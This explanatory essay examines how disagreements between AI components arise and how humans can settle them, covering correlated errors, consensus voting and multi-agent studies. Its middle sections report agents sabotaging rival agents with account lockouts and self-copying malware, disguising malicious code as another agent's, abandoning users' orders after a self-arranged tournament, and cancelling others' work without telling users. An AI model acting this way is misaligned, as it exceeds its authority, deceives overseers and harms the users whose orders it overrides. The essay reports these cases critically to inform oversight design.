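# Disputes between AI systems over what happened, and how to bring them to a human

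## What a dispute between AI systems is, and what agreement is worth

A dispute between AI systems arises when two of them, working in the same operation, give incompatible accounts of the same data. Operators often divide a task among several AI models, so that one does the work while others check, grade or audit it. Each model with its own role is a component, and a component that uses tools to act over many steps is an agent. A component's report is what it says it observed or did, and its interpretation is what it concludes from its observations. When reports or interpretations clash, the operator can pass the dispute, with its evidence, to a human with the authority to decide it, which is called escalation. Escalation takes people's time, so the designers of the operation need to know how much they can learn from a disagreement and how far to trust agreement between components.

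### Three kinds of dispute

Suppose a sensor on the casing of a waterworks pump logs one vibration reading a minute, and two components read the log every morning. One morning, component A reports a fault and component B reports normal operation. These conflicting reports could reflect several different kinds of disagreement.

The dispute may be over the data. A reports a reading of 9.2 millimetres per second at 03:14, while B reports that no reading that night went above 6.8. They cannot both be right, and anyone can check the log entry for 03:14. The log is the raw record, the original data before any component has summarised or interpreted them. Even so, if the sensor has worked loose, the log shows what the sensor recorded but may not show how much the pump shook.

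A and B may instead agree on the 9.2 but dispute what it means. A concludes that a bearing is wearing out, while B concludes that the pump had just started, since pumps shake when they start. The log settles this only if it contains a fact that distinguishes the two interpretations, such as a start command at 03:13. Otherwise somebody has to inspect the bearing or judge from the available evidence.

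A and B may instead agree on the reading and the start-up but disagree about whether B should have reported the reading. A applies a rule that every reading above 8 goes into the morning report, while B leaves this one out because it considers it harmless. The log can prove that B's report omits a reading, but whether the omission was wrong depends on the operator's instructions. If those don't cover the case, only the operator can decide.

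*VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' work on long tasks, uses much the same division but applies it to claims on which several attempts at a task agree. A component called the challenger recomputes values from the raw inputs, tests interpretations against the file named in the task or the definition in a workbook, and compares the finished work with the task description to find requirements that every attempt missed. Omissions are harder to find because they appear in no document, so someone must first think to look for them. There would have been no dispute at the waterworks if A and B had both left out the 9.2.

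When the raw record can settle a dispute, comparing reports is a poor substitute for reading it. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment that shows why. A model receives three earlier reports on, for example, the state of a warehouse dispatch, with a warning that they may be stale or wrong. It has neither the source record nor a tool to open it. The experimenters chose the true value at random, so the model's training can't help it correct three wrong reports. A separate verification step reads the source and writes down the value.

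### Why copies of one model disagree

Two copies of one model can disagree even though they have the same weights (the numbers that training sets). A model's output also depends on everything in its input, and two copies working as separate components seldom have the same input.

AI systems can disagree because they have different context. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), worker agents read documents, some of which contain conflicting figures, and report to a lead agent. The workers' reports omitted one or both figures in 73.2% of cases when separate workers read them, and in 50.5% when one worker read both. Even when both figures reached the lead, it flagged the conflict in only 17.1% of cases if they came from separate workers, compared with 72.2% if they came from one. Those workers read different documents rather than a shared log, but two components with one log are in a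 similar position if A reads it minute by minute and B reads a daily summary. Splitting the context then produces conflicting reports and makes it likely that the conflict disappears before any human sees it.

A model's role and instructions affect its verdict even when the context is identical. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the same account of a failure twice and changed only its role, which was either the agent reflecting on its own work or an outside auditor. The model had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one. On 100 accounts involving a planning agent and an executing agent, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict with its role in 26, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 39. In 23 of its 26 reversals, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the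 auditor, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

These accounts were ambiguous by design, which inflates the rates. Li and colleagues therefore also built failures with a known cause, either an earlier step that did not supply the necessary evidence or faulty reasoning from evidence that was supplied. On questions about financial data, swapping a model's role still changed its verdict in 18% to 53% of cases across three open models. So an auditor and a worker can disagree about a failure even when they have the same evidence. A human deciding such a dispute should know which role each component had.

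### Why they fail together

Copies that disagree about blame still tend to make the same mistakes. This tendency of components to be wrong on the same cases is called correlated error, and it often arises because they share a model or training data. Giving the copies different roles does little to reduce it. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) measured the case-by-case correlation between the errors of copies of Qwen-2.5-32B, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the copies always err together. The correlation was 0.69 for copies with the same persona and 0.65 for copies with different personas. For a second model, Gemma-4, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64.

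Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three agents that all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert had to decide whether a given text supports a claim, and after a first round each saw the others' arguments. The second round added little new. Rewriting the role prompts helped somewhat, but on 49 of 120 test items the panel was wrong under every version Ji tried. The agents could point one another to overlooked details, but they could not bring in a source that none of them had or a way of reading that their shared model lacked. Discussion can even reduce the variety of views through conformity, when an agent gives up its own view because it has seen the others'.

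A role overturns a quarter of the verdicts in one experiment but barely changes the correlation in another. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the role decides the verdict when the evidence is close to even, and has little effect when the model misreads the evidence or lacks the knowledge to judge it.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that two checkers answer the same yes/no question and that each is wrong with probability p. Let X be 1 when the first checker is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let Y be the same for the second. Both have mean p and variance p(1−p). The product XY is 1 only when both are wrong, so the covariance of X and Y is P(both wrong) − p². The correlation r is this covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives

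P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1−p).

The same formula follows more intuitively from the model of shared failures in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). With probability r the two checkers share a single outcome, and otherwise they err independently. Both are therefore wrong with probability r·p + (1−r)·p².

The first checker is wrong alone with probability p − P(both wrong), or p(1−p)(1−r), and so is the second. On a yes/no question they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone, hence

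P(disagree) = 2p(1−p)(1−r).

Disagreement reveals a share (1−p)(1−r) of one checker's errors, which is p(1−p)(1−r) divided by p. The table shows this share for p = 10%. The row for r = 0.69 uses the correlation between copies of Qwen given above, and the row for r = 0.39 uses the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured between nine models from seven families.

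| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of one checker's errors revealed | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 55% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.69 | 7.2% | 5.6% | 28% | 7.6% |

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, disagreements in a thousand cases fall from 180 to 90, but the errors that both checkers make rise from 10 to 55. An operator who counts only disputes would mistake this for an improvement.

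When two checkers disagree on a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, whatever the correlation r between their errors. If their error rates are equal, either is equally likely to be the wrong one. How much their agreement is worth depends on r. A single checker is wrong 10% of the time, and a second one's agreement may reduce that to 1.2% or only to 7.6%. The operator cannot work out r from the answers alone, so someone has to measure it on cases with known answers.

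### What the measurements found

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling models can replace checking their answers. They asked five open models from three families (Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen) yes/no questions from four sets, covering factual knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and forecasts of events after the models' training. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). They then combined the answers using five rules, including majority vote and weighting by stated confidence. No rule consistently beat a single answer, and on the forecasts every rule performed at chance level.

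A single model often repeated the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems and looked at the problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong attempts. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the range was 20% to 63%. Raising the temperature on the yes/no questions changed a model's most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases, so asking the same model again with more randomness does little to check its first answer.

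Across models the picture was similar. On 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. This figure can't be used as r in the formula above, because it counts matching answers only among cases that are already wrong. It is still striking, because these problems have so many possible wrong answers. To find out whether common knowledge explains such agreement, the experimenters also showed the models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D. No knowledge could help with this task, yet the correlation between some pairs of models reached 0.35. They infer that models share built-in leanings as well as facts. That seems right, but a shared tendency to pick one letter is quite different from misreading a pump's log in the same way.

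The study has only 35 expert questions and leaves out the strongest commercial models, though there is little reason to expect those models to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models and reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

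Using models from different families helps more on some tasks than on others. Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, though each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations checked product data, the gap was wider, 0.53 against 0.34, and the panel did better than any single judge in it. Simply adding more judges provides little extra information. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimate that 32 judges carry about as much information as two independent votes, when one counts only whether each judge is right or wrong. They also found that replacing one or two strong but redundant members with weaker, less similar ones made a small panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

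Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Kohli's nine judges had to decide how one sentence bears on another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and split on 681. The panel's majority verdict was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items and 36.9% of the split ones, so roughly 250 of its 280 errors were on split items. Sending every split to a person, as some content-moderation systems do with certain disagreements, could have caught nine in ten of the panel's errors, if the person had time to review two thirds of the items and always decided correctly.

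The judges agreed on the other 29 errors, so no dispute flagged them. Kohli calculates that a unanimous verdict from independent judges of the same quality would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, which would have left almost no such errors. To find them, someone has to check the raw record in undisputed cases. The challenger in *VeriHarness* does this selectively, starting with the agreed claims where a check seems most likely to expose an error that matters to the task. If the challenger runs on the same model as the components it checks, its mistakes in choosing what to check may be correlated with theirs.

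## Three agents with incompatible orders on one server

The two components at the waterworks could only write reports, but an agent can also change the system it reports on. If it misjudges what another agent is doing, it can cause damage before any human learns of the dispute. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which this happened with every model. The report also covers tests of how agents handle a lying informant and facts that only one agent knows.

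### The set-up

The researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and gave them a fourth machine to share. The shared machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each agent had an order to migrate the backend by rewriting it in another language and putting the new version into service. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each of six models. The Italian news article *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) lists the models as Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

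Any one of these orders would be an ordinary job for a coding agent, but only one version can serve as the backend. *Claim Plane* (2026), which describes a control system for coding agents that work in parallel, calls this an authority conflict, in which two workers claim incompatible rights over the same code. Developers more often notice an integration conflict, in which finished changes don't fit together. The three agents had an authority conflict before any of them changed a line, but they could not know it until their changes interfered with each other.

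A behaviour seen in real deployment inspired the design, according to Anthropic, which does not describe the case.

### How the agents came to sabotage one another

When one agent puts its version into service, it displaces another agent's. The second agent can easily establish that a program it did not write is running where its own should be. This could mean that someone is sabotaging the migration or that someone has different orders. All the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

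The shared machine's log could not show which of the two explanations was right, because it recorded what each account did but not what its owner had been asked to do. That information was in the other agents' instructions. Because the agents were copies of one model, they were also prone to the same misreading. Each treated its own overwriting as doing its job and its peers' overwriting as an attack. This resembles the role-dependent blame that Li and colleagues found, but Anthropic did not test for that pattern, so the parallel is only suggestive.

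The agents then retaliated by disabling one another's user accounts, running programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' work, and deploying malware that could copy itself. Anthropic reports that the sabotage became increasingly aggressive.

Retaliation also changed the evidence. In the first minutes, a careful agent would not have ruled out the innocent explanation. Later, the machine held traces of real attacks, and an agent that concluded its peers were attacking it would have been right about the attacks but wrong about how the fight began. A human who arrives at that stage should start with the three orders and the earliest log entries, because the most recent entries show only the fight.

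### Code disguised as another agent's

In some runs the agents also hid who had done what. Anthropic found malicious code disguised as another agent's. The report quotes the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem. An Opus 4.6 agent with the Rust order planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave an innocuous name to a program that attacked its rivals, and presented it as a system health monitor.

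The Opus 4.6 agent disguised its program as the TypeScript agent's work, apparently for protection. Anyone who later relied on the program's description of itself would have concluded that the TypeScript agent was responsible for it. This makes it a case of framing, even if blame was not the purpose, whereas a program disguised as part of the system would have left an investigator without a culprit.

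The advice to consult the raw record is harder to follow here because the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, and an agent with such rights can often alter the evidence of what happened. A log is more trustworthy if the agents cannot write to it, for example because the operator keeps a copy elsewhere. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, which exposed the disguises quoted above. They do not report how often agents disguised their code or how often the disguise misled another agent.

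### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorts the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ends by force when one agent shuts the others out, and by passivity when all but one refuse to continue. It ends in a truce when all three agree to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs did not settle within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, about 60% of runs ended by force, according to Bai, and dozens more never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

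With 120 runs per model, chance cannot explain a gap this wide. But the four groups are based only on how the fighting stopped, which is a poor guide to what happened to the users' orders. The table separates truces in which the agents stood down from truces in which they held a contest, because the results for users are very different.

| Ending | What stops the fighting | What happens to the three orders |
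|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent removes the others' access | One agent can finish, two cannot |
| Passivity | All but one agent withdraw | One agent can finish, two give up |
| Truce by standing down | All agents agree to stop | All three wait for a decision |
| Truce by contest | All agents accept the result | The winner finishes, two give up |
| Not settled | Nothing within four hours | No migration is secure |

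### Truces that followed a lockout

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed the lockout, and all three agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so the 98% for Mythos 5 is the share of runs that ended in agreement, including some in which an agent had used force.

An agent that had locked the others out may have given up that advantage because it saw the lockout as an emergency measure. A Mythos Preview agent, considering whether to revoke its peers' access, called the step "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the service unusable. Once the overwriting has stopped, the agent has time to work out what the others were trying to do, and if it concludes that they had orders of their own, it no longer has a reason to keep them out. This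 explanation fits the sequence of events, but Anthropic did not test it.

Anthropic comments that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action sooner. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which Anthropic published two months earlier, is consistent with this. It reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some of those cases, measurements inside the model indicated that it was aware that the action was transgressive. A model can evidently have a high truce rate and still be ready to use force.

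### Apologies and requests for a human

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that their peers had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They wrote apologies in text files or in commit messages, the notes that accompany changes to code. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

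The second sentence is the useful one for whoever takes over. It mentions a daemon, a program that runs in the background, which a person can look for and confirm is gone. The admission also identifies the agent responsible, which corrects any false attribution caused by the disguise.

The apology is weaker evidence. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of agents making risky decisions in pairs, found that the agents' statements about who was responsible had little connection with how they had compromised, and it cautions against relying on self-reports for oversight. An apology can describe one program accurately and leave out another, so somebody has to check the clean-up on the machine itself.

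Agents that reach a truce still have to ask a human to settle the dispute, because only the users have the authority to choose a language. Some agents did ask after a fight, but Anthropic reports no run in which a person answered, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' explanations would have enabled a person to decide well.

### The tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves. They proposed a tournament, compared the application's performance in each language and let the winner keep the code. Anthropic describes this as emergent behaviour.

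In its reasoning, one Rust agent arrived at the proposal by looking for an objective criterion that everyone could verify, and it expected Rust to win on such a criterion. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing measures for the results they will give). Rust did win, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

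Rust has a reputation for fast programs, so performance was a convenient criterion for the Rust agent to choose. The measurements may still have been accurate, and anyone could repeat them, but the tournament could not establish whether performance was the reason for migrating. One user might want Go because the backend team knows it, and another might want TypeScript because the rest of the application already uses it, but neither reason would affect the results of a speed test.

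The losing agents' consent doesn't show that the criterion was fair either. They ran on the same model as the winning Rust agent, so an argument that seemed principled to it was likely to seem principled to them.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement left out what two of the users wanted. A defender of the tournament could reply that two users were bound to be disappointed, because the orders were incompatible. The tournament at least ended the sabotage, left a working backend and was decided by a test that others can check. If no human is available for days, that is better than a fight that makes the service unusable.

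But standing down also ends the sabotage, and it leaves the choice open. The tournament settles the choice, which the agents had no authority to do. They could have run the same tests and sent the results to the users as evidence, without handing over the code. If a user had then chosen Rust, the dispute would have been resolved. If no user hears about the tournament, the dispute will resurface when someone who ordered a Go backend finds one in Rust.

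Agents can reasonably settle some conflicts on their own. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents declare what they intend to change and a coordinator reports any overlap before they start. In its example, one agent had to fix an urgent security flaw in files that another had to reorganise. Asked separately, both concluded that the security fix should go first. The reorganisation could follow, so neither user lost anything. But no order of work can reconcile three migrations to three different languages. A coordinator that compared the declared plans could let the agents settle questions of order and refer incompatible goals to the users before the first account lockout.

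Training may not easily remove the problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that developers want agents to keep to their assigned goals when a group pursues something else, but without taking extreme action. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents that kept escalating followed their orders too rigidly, while the tournament's losers abandoned theirs without asking. Anderson warns that strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely, a concern prompted by the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

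### How far the results extend

Every agent in the experiment was a Claude model. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents the administrator rights that made the lockouts possible. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, and that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code. The percentages therefore describe what happens once such a conflict exists, but don't measure how often one will arise.

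Agents are often in a position to receive conflicting orders. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a common scenario in large software projects, in which programmers each delegate work on the same code to their own agent and the agents may be unaware of each other. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to public projects, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. Most of these overlaps are presumably harmless, and even two proposals that edit the same lines are a much milder conflict than orders that cannot both be carried out.

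Models from companies other than Anthropic also disrupt existing tasks to complete their own. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from six families on 268 cases in which an agent's task needed something another task was already using, such as a graphics processor, a locked file or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and caused the existing one to fail. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max the highest, at 61.2%.

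Misunderstanding explains only part of this. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the existing task. When agents reported the conflict to the user, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and stopped to let the user decide in only 19.4%. A separate check of successful takeovers found that in 31.9% the final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. One Qwen3.8-Max agent, asked to book a room for eight people, cancelled a team's recurring meeting and reported only that it had made the booking and sent the invitations.

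Xie and colleagues also tried a one-sentence instruction to avoid affecting existing work. It cut the rate of successful takeovers by about six percentage points, to 38.2%. They recommend technical limits as well, including narrower permissions and tools that show who owns a resource. Narrower permissions would have prevented many of the lockouts in Anthropic's experiment, but three agents allowed to replace the backend could still have kept replacing one another's versions.

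The existing tasks in ClashBench were ordinary programs, which cannot retaliate or negotiate. The results therefore support the finding that agents make the first hostile move, but they do not test the truces. They also suggest that outcomes may not depend on the model alone. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case through two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), its decision whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons. Anthropic ran all its agents through one harness, Claude Code.

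The largest remaining gap in testing is groups that mix models from several companies. Copies of one model can escalate together, but they can also accept the same compromise. In another of Anthropic's tests, a repeated game in which players gain by cooperating but can each profit from betraying the rest, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Three copies of Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, but another company's agent may respond differently to a truce proposed by Mythos 5.

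## Conflicting reports about something the reader cannot see

Someone investigating the fight over the shared server could read the three orders and inspect the machine. Often, though, the person or component that must decide has only reports. Anthropic's August study includes two tests of that situation, one with a lying informant and one with honest agents who each know something the others don't.

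### One liar among four scouts

In the first test, the listener, a Claude model, makes 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, who report on overlapping parts of the world, such as the speed on a certain route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source may be unreliable.

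The listener can catch the liar because of the overlap. Suppose scouts P, Q and R are honest, S lies, and the listener has to choose the faster of two roads on two occasions. Speeds are in kilometres per hour.

| Decision | Road | True speed | Honest reports | S reports | Average of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge | 30 | P: 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | Hill | 50 | Q: 50, R: 50 | nothing | 50 |
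| 2 | Tunnel | 60 | Q: 60 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | Coast | 40 | P: 40, R: 40 | nothing | 40 |

A listener that averages all the reports takes the bridge in the first decision and travels at only 30. It can tell from the reports on the bridge that P or S is wrong, but not which. In the second decision, S also contradicts Q. If only one scout is unreliable, it must be S, because only S took part in both conflicts. A listener that now ignores S's reports correctly chooses the tunnel, while one that keeps averaging takes the slower coast road.

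Anthropic uses two policies as baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all reports even when they contradict each other, and "learn who lies" excludes a scout as soon as contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routing decisions fell to about 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Choosing between two routes at random would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the Sonnet models gained rather little from the three honest scouts. Newer models generally did better, and the models' ordering held in four different scenarios.

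Even a perfect bookkeeper needs time to identify the liar. If S lies in a share q of the decisions, its second lie comes after 2/q decisions on average. That is four decisions for q = 50%, but ten for q = 20%, which is most of an episode. The wait is longer if some lies concern a road that no other scout has seen. An occasional liar is therefore harder to catch, though it does less damage. The bookkeeping doesn't require a language model. An operator could use an ordinary program to list every contradiction and the scouts involved, and give the list to whoever has to decide.

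The exclusion rule depends on the scouts having looked separately. If P and Q had both relied on one faulty sensor, they would have agreed with each other and contradicted S, and the rule would have excluded the only scout that was right. Scouts who read the same traffic bulletin can't check each other's reports the way scouts who each drove over the bridge can. Reading the same material can also push components towards the same action. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies the share of documents that trading agents have in common and, as the title indicates, links greater overlap to herding.

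### Facts that only one agent knows

In the second test, no agent lies. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then each votes. The facts all four share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that should settle the choice in favour of the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Suppose the agents are choosing between two job candidates, Adams and Baker, and every fact carries the same weight. All four agents know the same three facts in favour of Adams. Each also knows one fact in favour of Baker that the others lack. Each agent therefore favours Adams by three facts to one, and a poll before the discussion would be unanimous. But together they know four facts in favour of Baker and only three in favour of Adams. All four votes rest on the same three facts, so they are not independent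 support for Adams.

Anthropic ran the test 400 times with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority in about 85% of runs, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. By comparison, four agents tossing coins would give the right option at least three votes 31% of the time. A single agent given every fact was right nearly 100% of the time. So the agents could weigh the evidence well, and the groups went wrong by failing to pool it.

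The group succeeds only if the agent with the private fact recognises that it matters and shares it, and the other agents give it weight although they cannot confirm it. Anthropic does not report how often each step failed. The difference matters to an operator because a human reading the transcript can find a fact that the group ignored, but not one that no agent mentioned.

Human groups have the same difficulty. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talked much more about information that everyone had than about information that only one member had. They were also significantly less likely to find the correct solution when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them. Anthropic similarly says that people either never volunteer the unshared facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

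Models other than Claude show the resemblance too. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found that groups of models consistently failed an initial set of hidden-profile tasks. They then collected 65 such tasks, adapting some from the human studies in that meta-analysis without changing which facts were shared. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related loss in open-ended discussions, where facts needed to understand an issue dropped out and the agents' positions grew more alike.

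Telling the group whom to listen to did not solve the problem in a study from Emory and Stanford, described in UA.News' *Дослідження Anthropic вказало на етичні ризики команд ШІ-агентів*, a Ukrainian summary of a CNBC report. Teams of agents fell short of their best member even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert, because they looked for a compromise between the expert and the rest. Anthropic's solo result, like *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, suggests that it is more promising to collect the facts themselves and give them all to one reader.

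### Why more suspicion cannot fix both failures

Suppose an operator, worried about lying scouts, tells the components to ignore any claim that has only one source. This works well on the roads. No other scout supports S's report of 90 on the bridge, so the listener ignores it. But in the hiring decision, the same instruction removes all four facts in favour of Baker, since each has a single source, and leaves only the three for Adams. The group then picks the wrong candidate every time. If the operator instead has the components accept whatever they hear, the group picks Baker, but the listener also accepts S's lies.

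Anthropic says of trust in general that a single level of trust that fixes one failure makes the other worse. But a listener can use a difference between the two cases. P saw the bridge and contradicts S about it, whereas nobody contradicts the fact about Baker. Only one agent had access to that fact, so nobody else could have confirmed it. The silence of the other three agents is evidence against a claim only if they were in a position to know whether it was true.

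To settle such a dispute, a human therefore needs to know, for each important claim, which components could have observed what it describes and what they reported. A count of how many components support each side omits this information. Comparing reports still won't expose a liar that lies only about things no one else sees. The human can then rely only on the raw record, if there is one, and the source's past reliability. Anthropic notes that people have institutions for this, such as courts that discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, but an agent usually starts with no reputation and no colleagues who remember it.

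Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that the two skills are compatible, even if a single level of suspicion can't produce both. Anthropic believes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus may not be evidence, but don't act on this without prompting. The obvious remedy would be to prompt them, and a study of debate between agents has tried something similar.

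### When agents change their answers after seeing others'

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the roughly 1,000 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered those questions again in three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The first condition is a control, because asking a model to think again may be enough to change its answer.

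In 37% of the 5,200 cases (one copy answering one question), the copy changed its answer without seeing any other copy's. Hao and colleagues therefore use the term "strict conformity" only when a copy keeps its answer after reconsidering alone but switches to another copy's answer after seeing only the answers. This happened in 960 (29%) of the 3,277 cases where the copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone.

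Of these 960 switches, 295 turned a right answer into a wrong one, 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. An earlier version of the paper reported much more harm, and *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) still cites it for the claim that 57% to 77% of strict conformity turned right answers into wrong ones. In the revised version, the share is 31%. Corrections were at least as frequent as new errors in all eight combinations of model and question set, although the difference was statistically clear only in the main one. Conformity here was not mostly harmful, but it was a poor sign of correctness, since 64% of the switches ended on a wrong answer.

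The results also depend on how many peers are right. Of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues chose the four peers' answers. The copy was right in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. One correct peer among four therefore made only a small difference, and an agent with the decisive fact in a hidden profile is in much the same position.

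Arguments can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In 500 cases that Hao and colleagues picked because the models seemed susceptible, GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it was given only the answer, and 87% when the answer came with a plausible but false argument. The rates were lower but also rose for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 20% to 37%) and Qwen3-Plus (from 23% to 54%).

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than the revised paper. Qu, Fu and Hu gave a model answers from simulated peers, whereas the peers' answers in Hao and colleagues' main experiment came from real copies. This may explain some of the difference, because an experimenter who writes the peers' answers also decides how often the peers offer a correction.

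Hao and colleagues then tried an instruction that encourages the agent to answer independently. They first gave it to copies that they knew to be right and judged most likely to give way, and accuracy in that group rose by about 15 percentage points. But an operator doesn't know which copies are right. When the researchers chose copies only by how likely they were to adopt a peer's answer, the instruction reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. This is the trade-off described in the previous section, in which greater independence protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

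The discussion also did not improve the group's decision. Before any exchange, a majority vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. Accuracy rose to 77.35% both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process and operators pay for). In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) likewise found that teams of ten copies of small open models did better when each copy corrected itself alone than when they debated without guidance. Both studies, like Ji's panel, used copies of one model with the same information, so no copy had anything new to contribute. In a hidden profile, the agents hold different information and cannot find the answer without an exchange.

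### How early answers carry a whole group

In a large operation, components may see the verdicts of those that reported before them, and early mistakes can then spread. If 21 components each observe something separately and are each right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 2.6% of cases when all of them report before seeing any other verdict. If they instead report in turn, each following its own observation unless the earlier verdicts outweigh it, then once one side leads by two, every later component agrees with that side whatever it has observed. Economists call this an information cascade.

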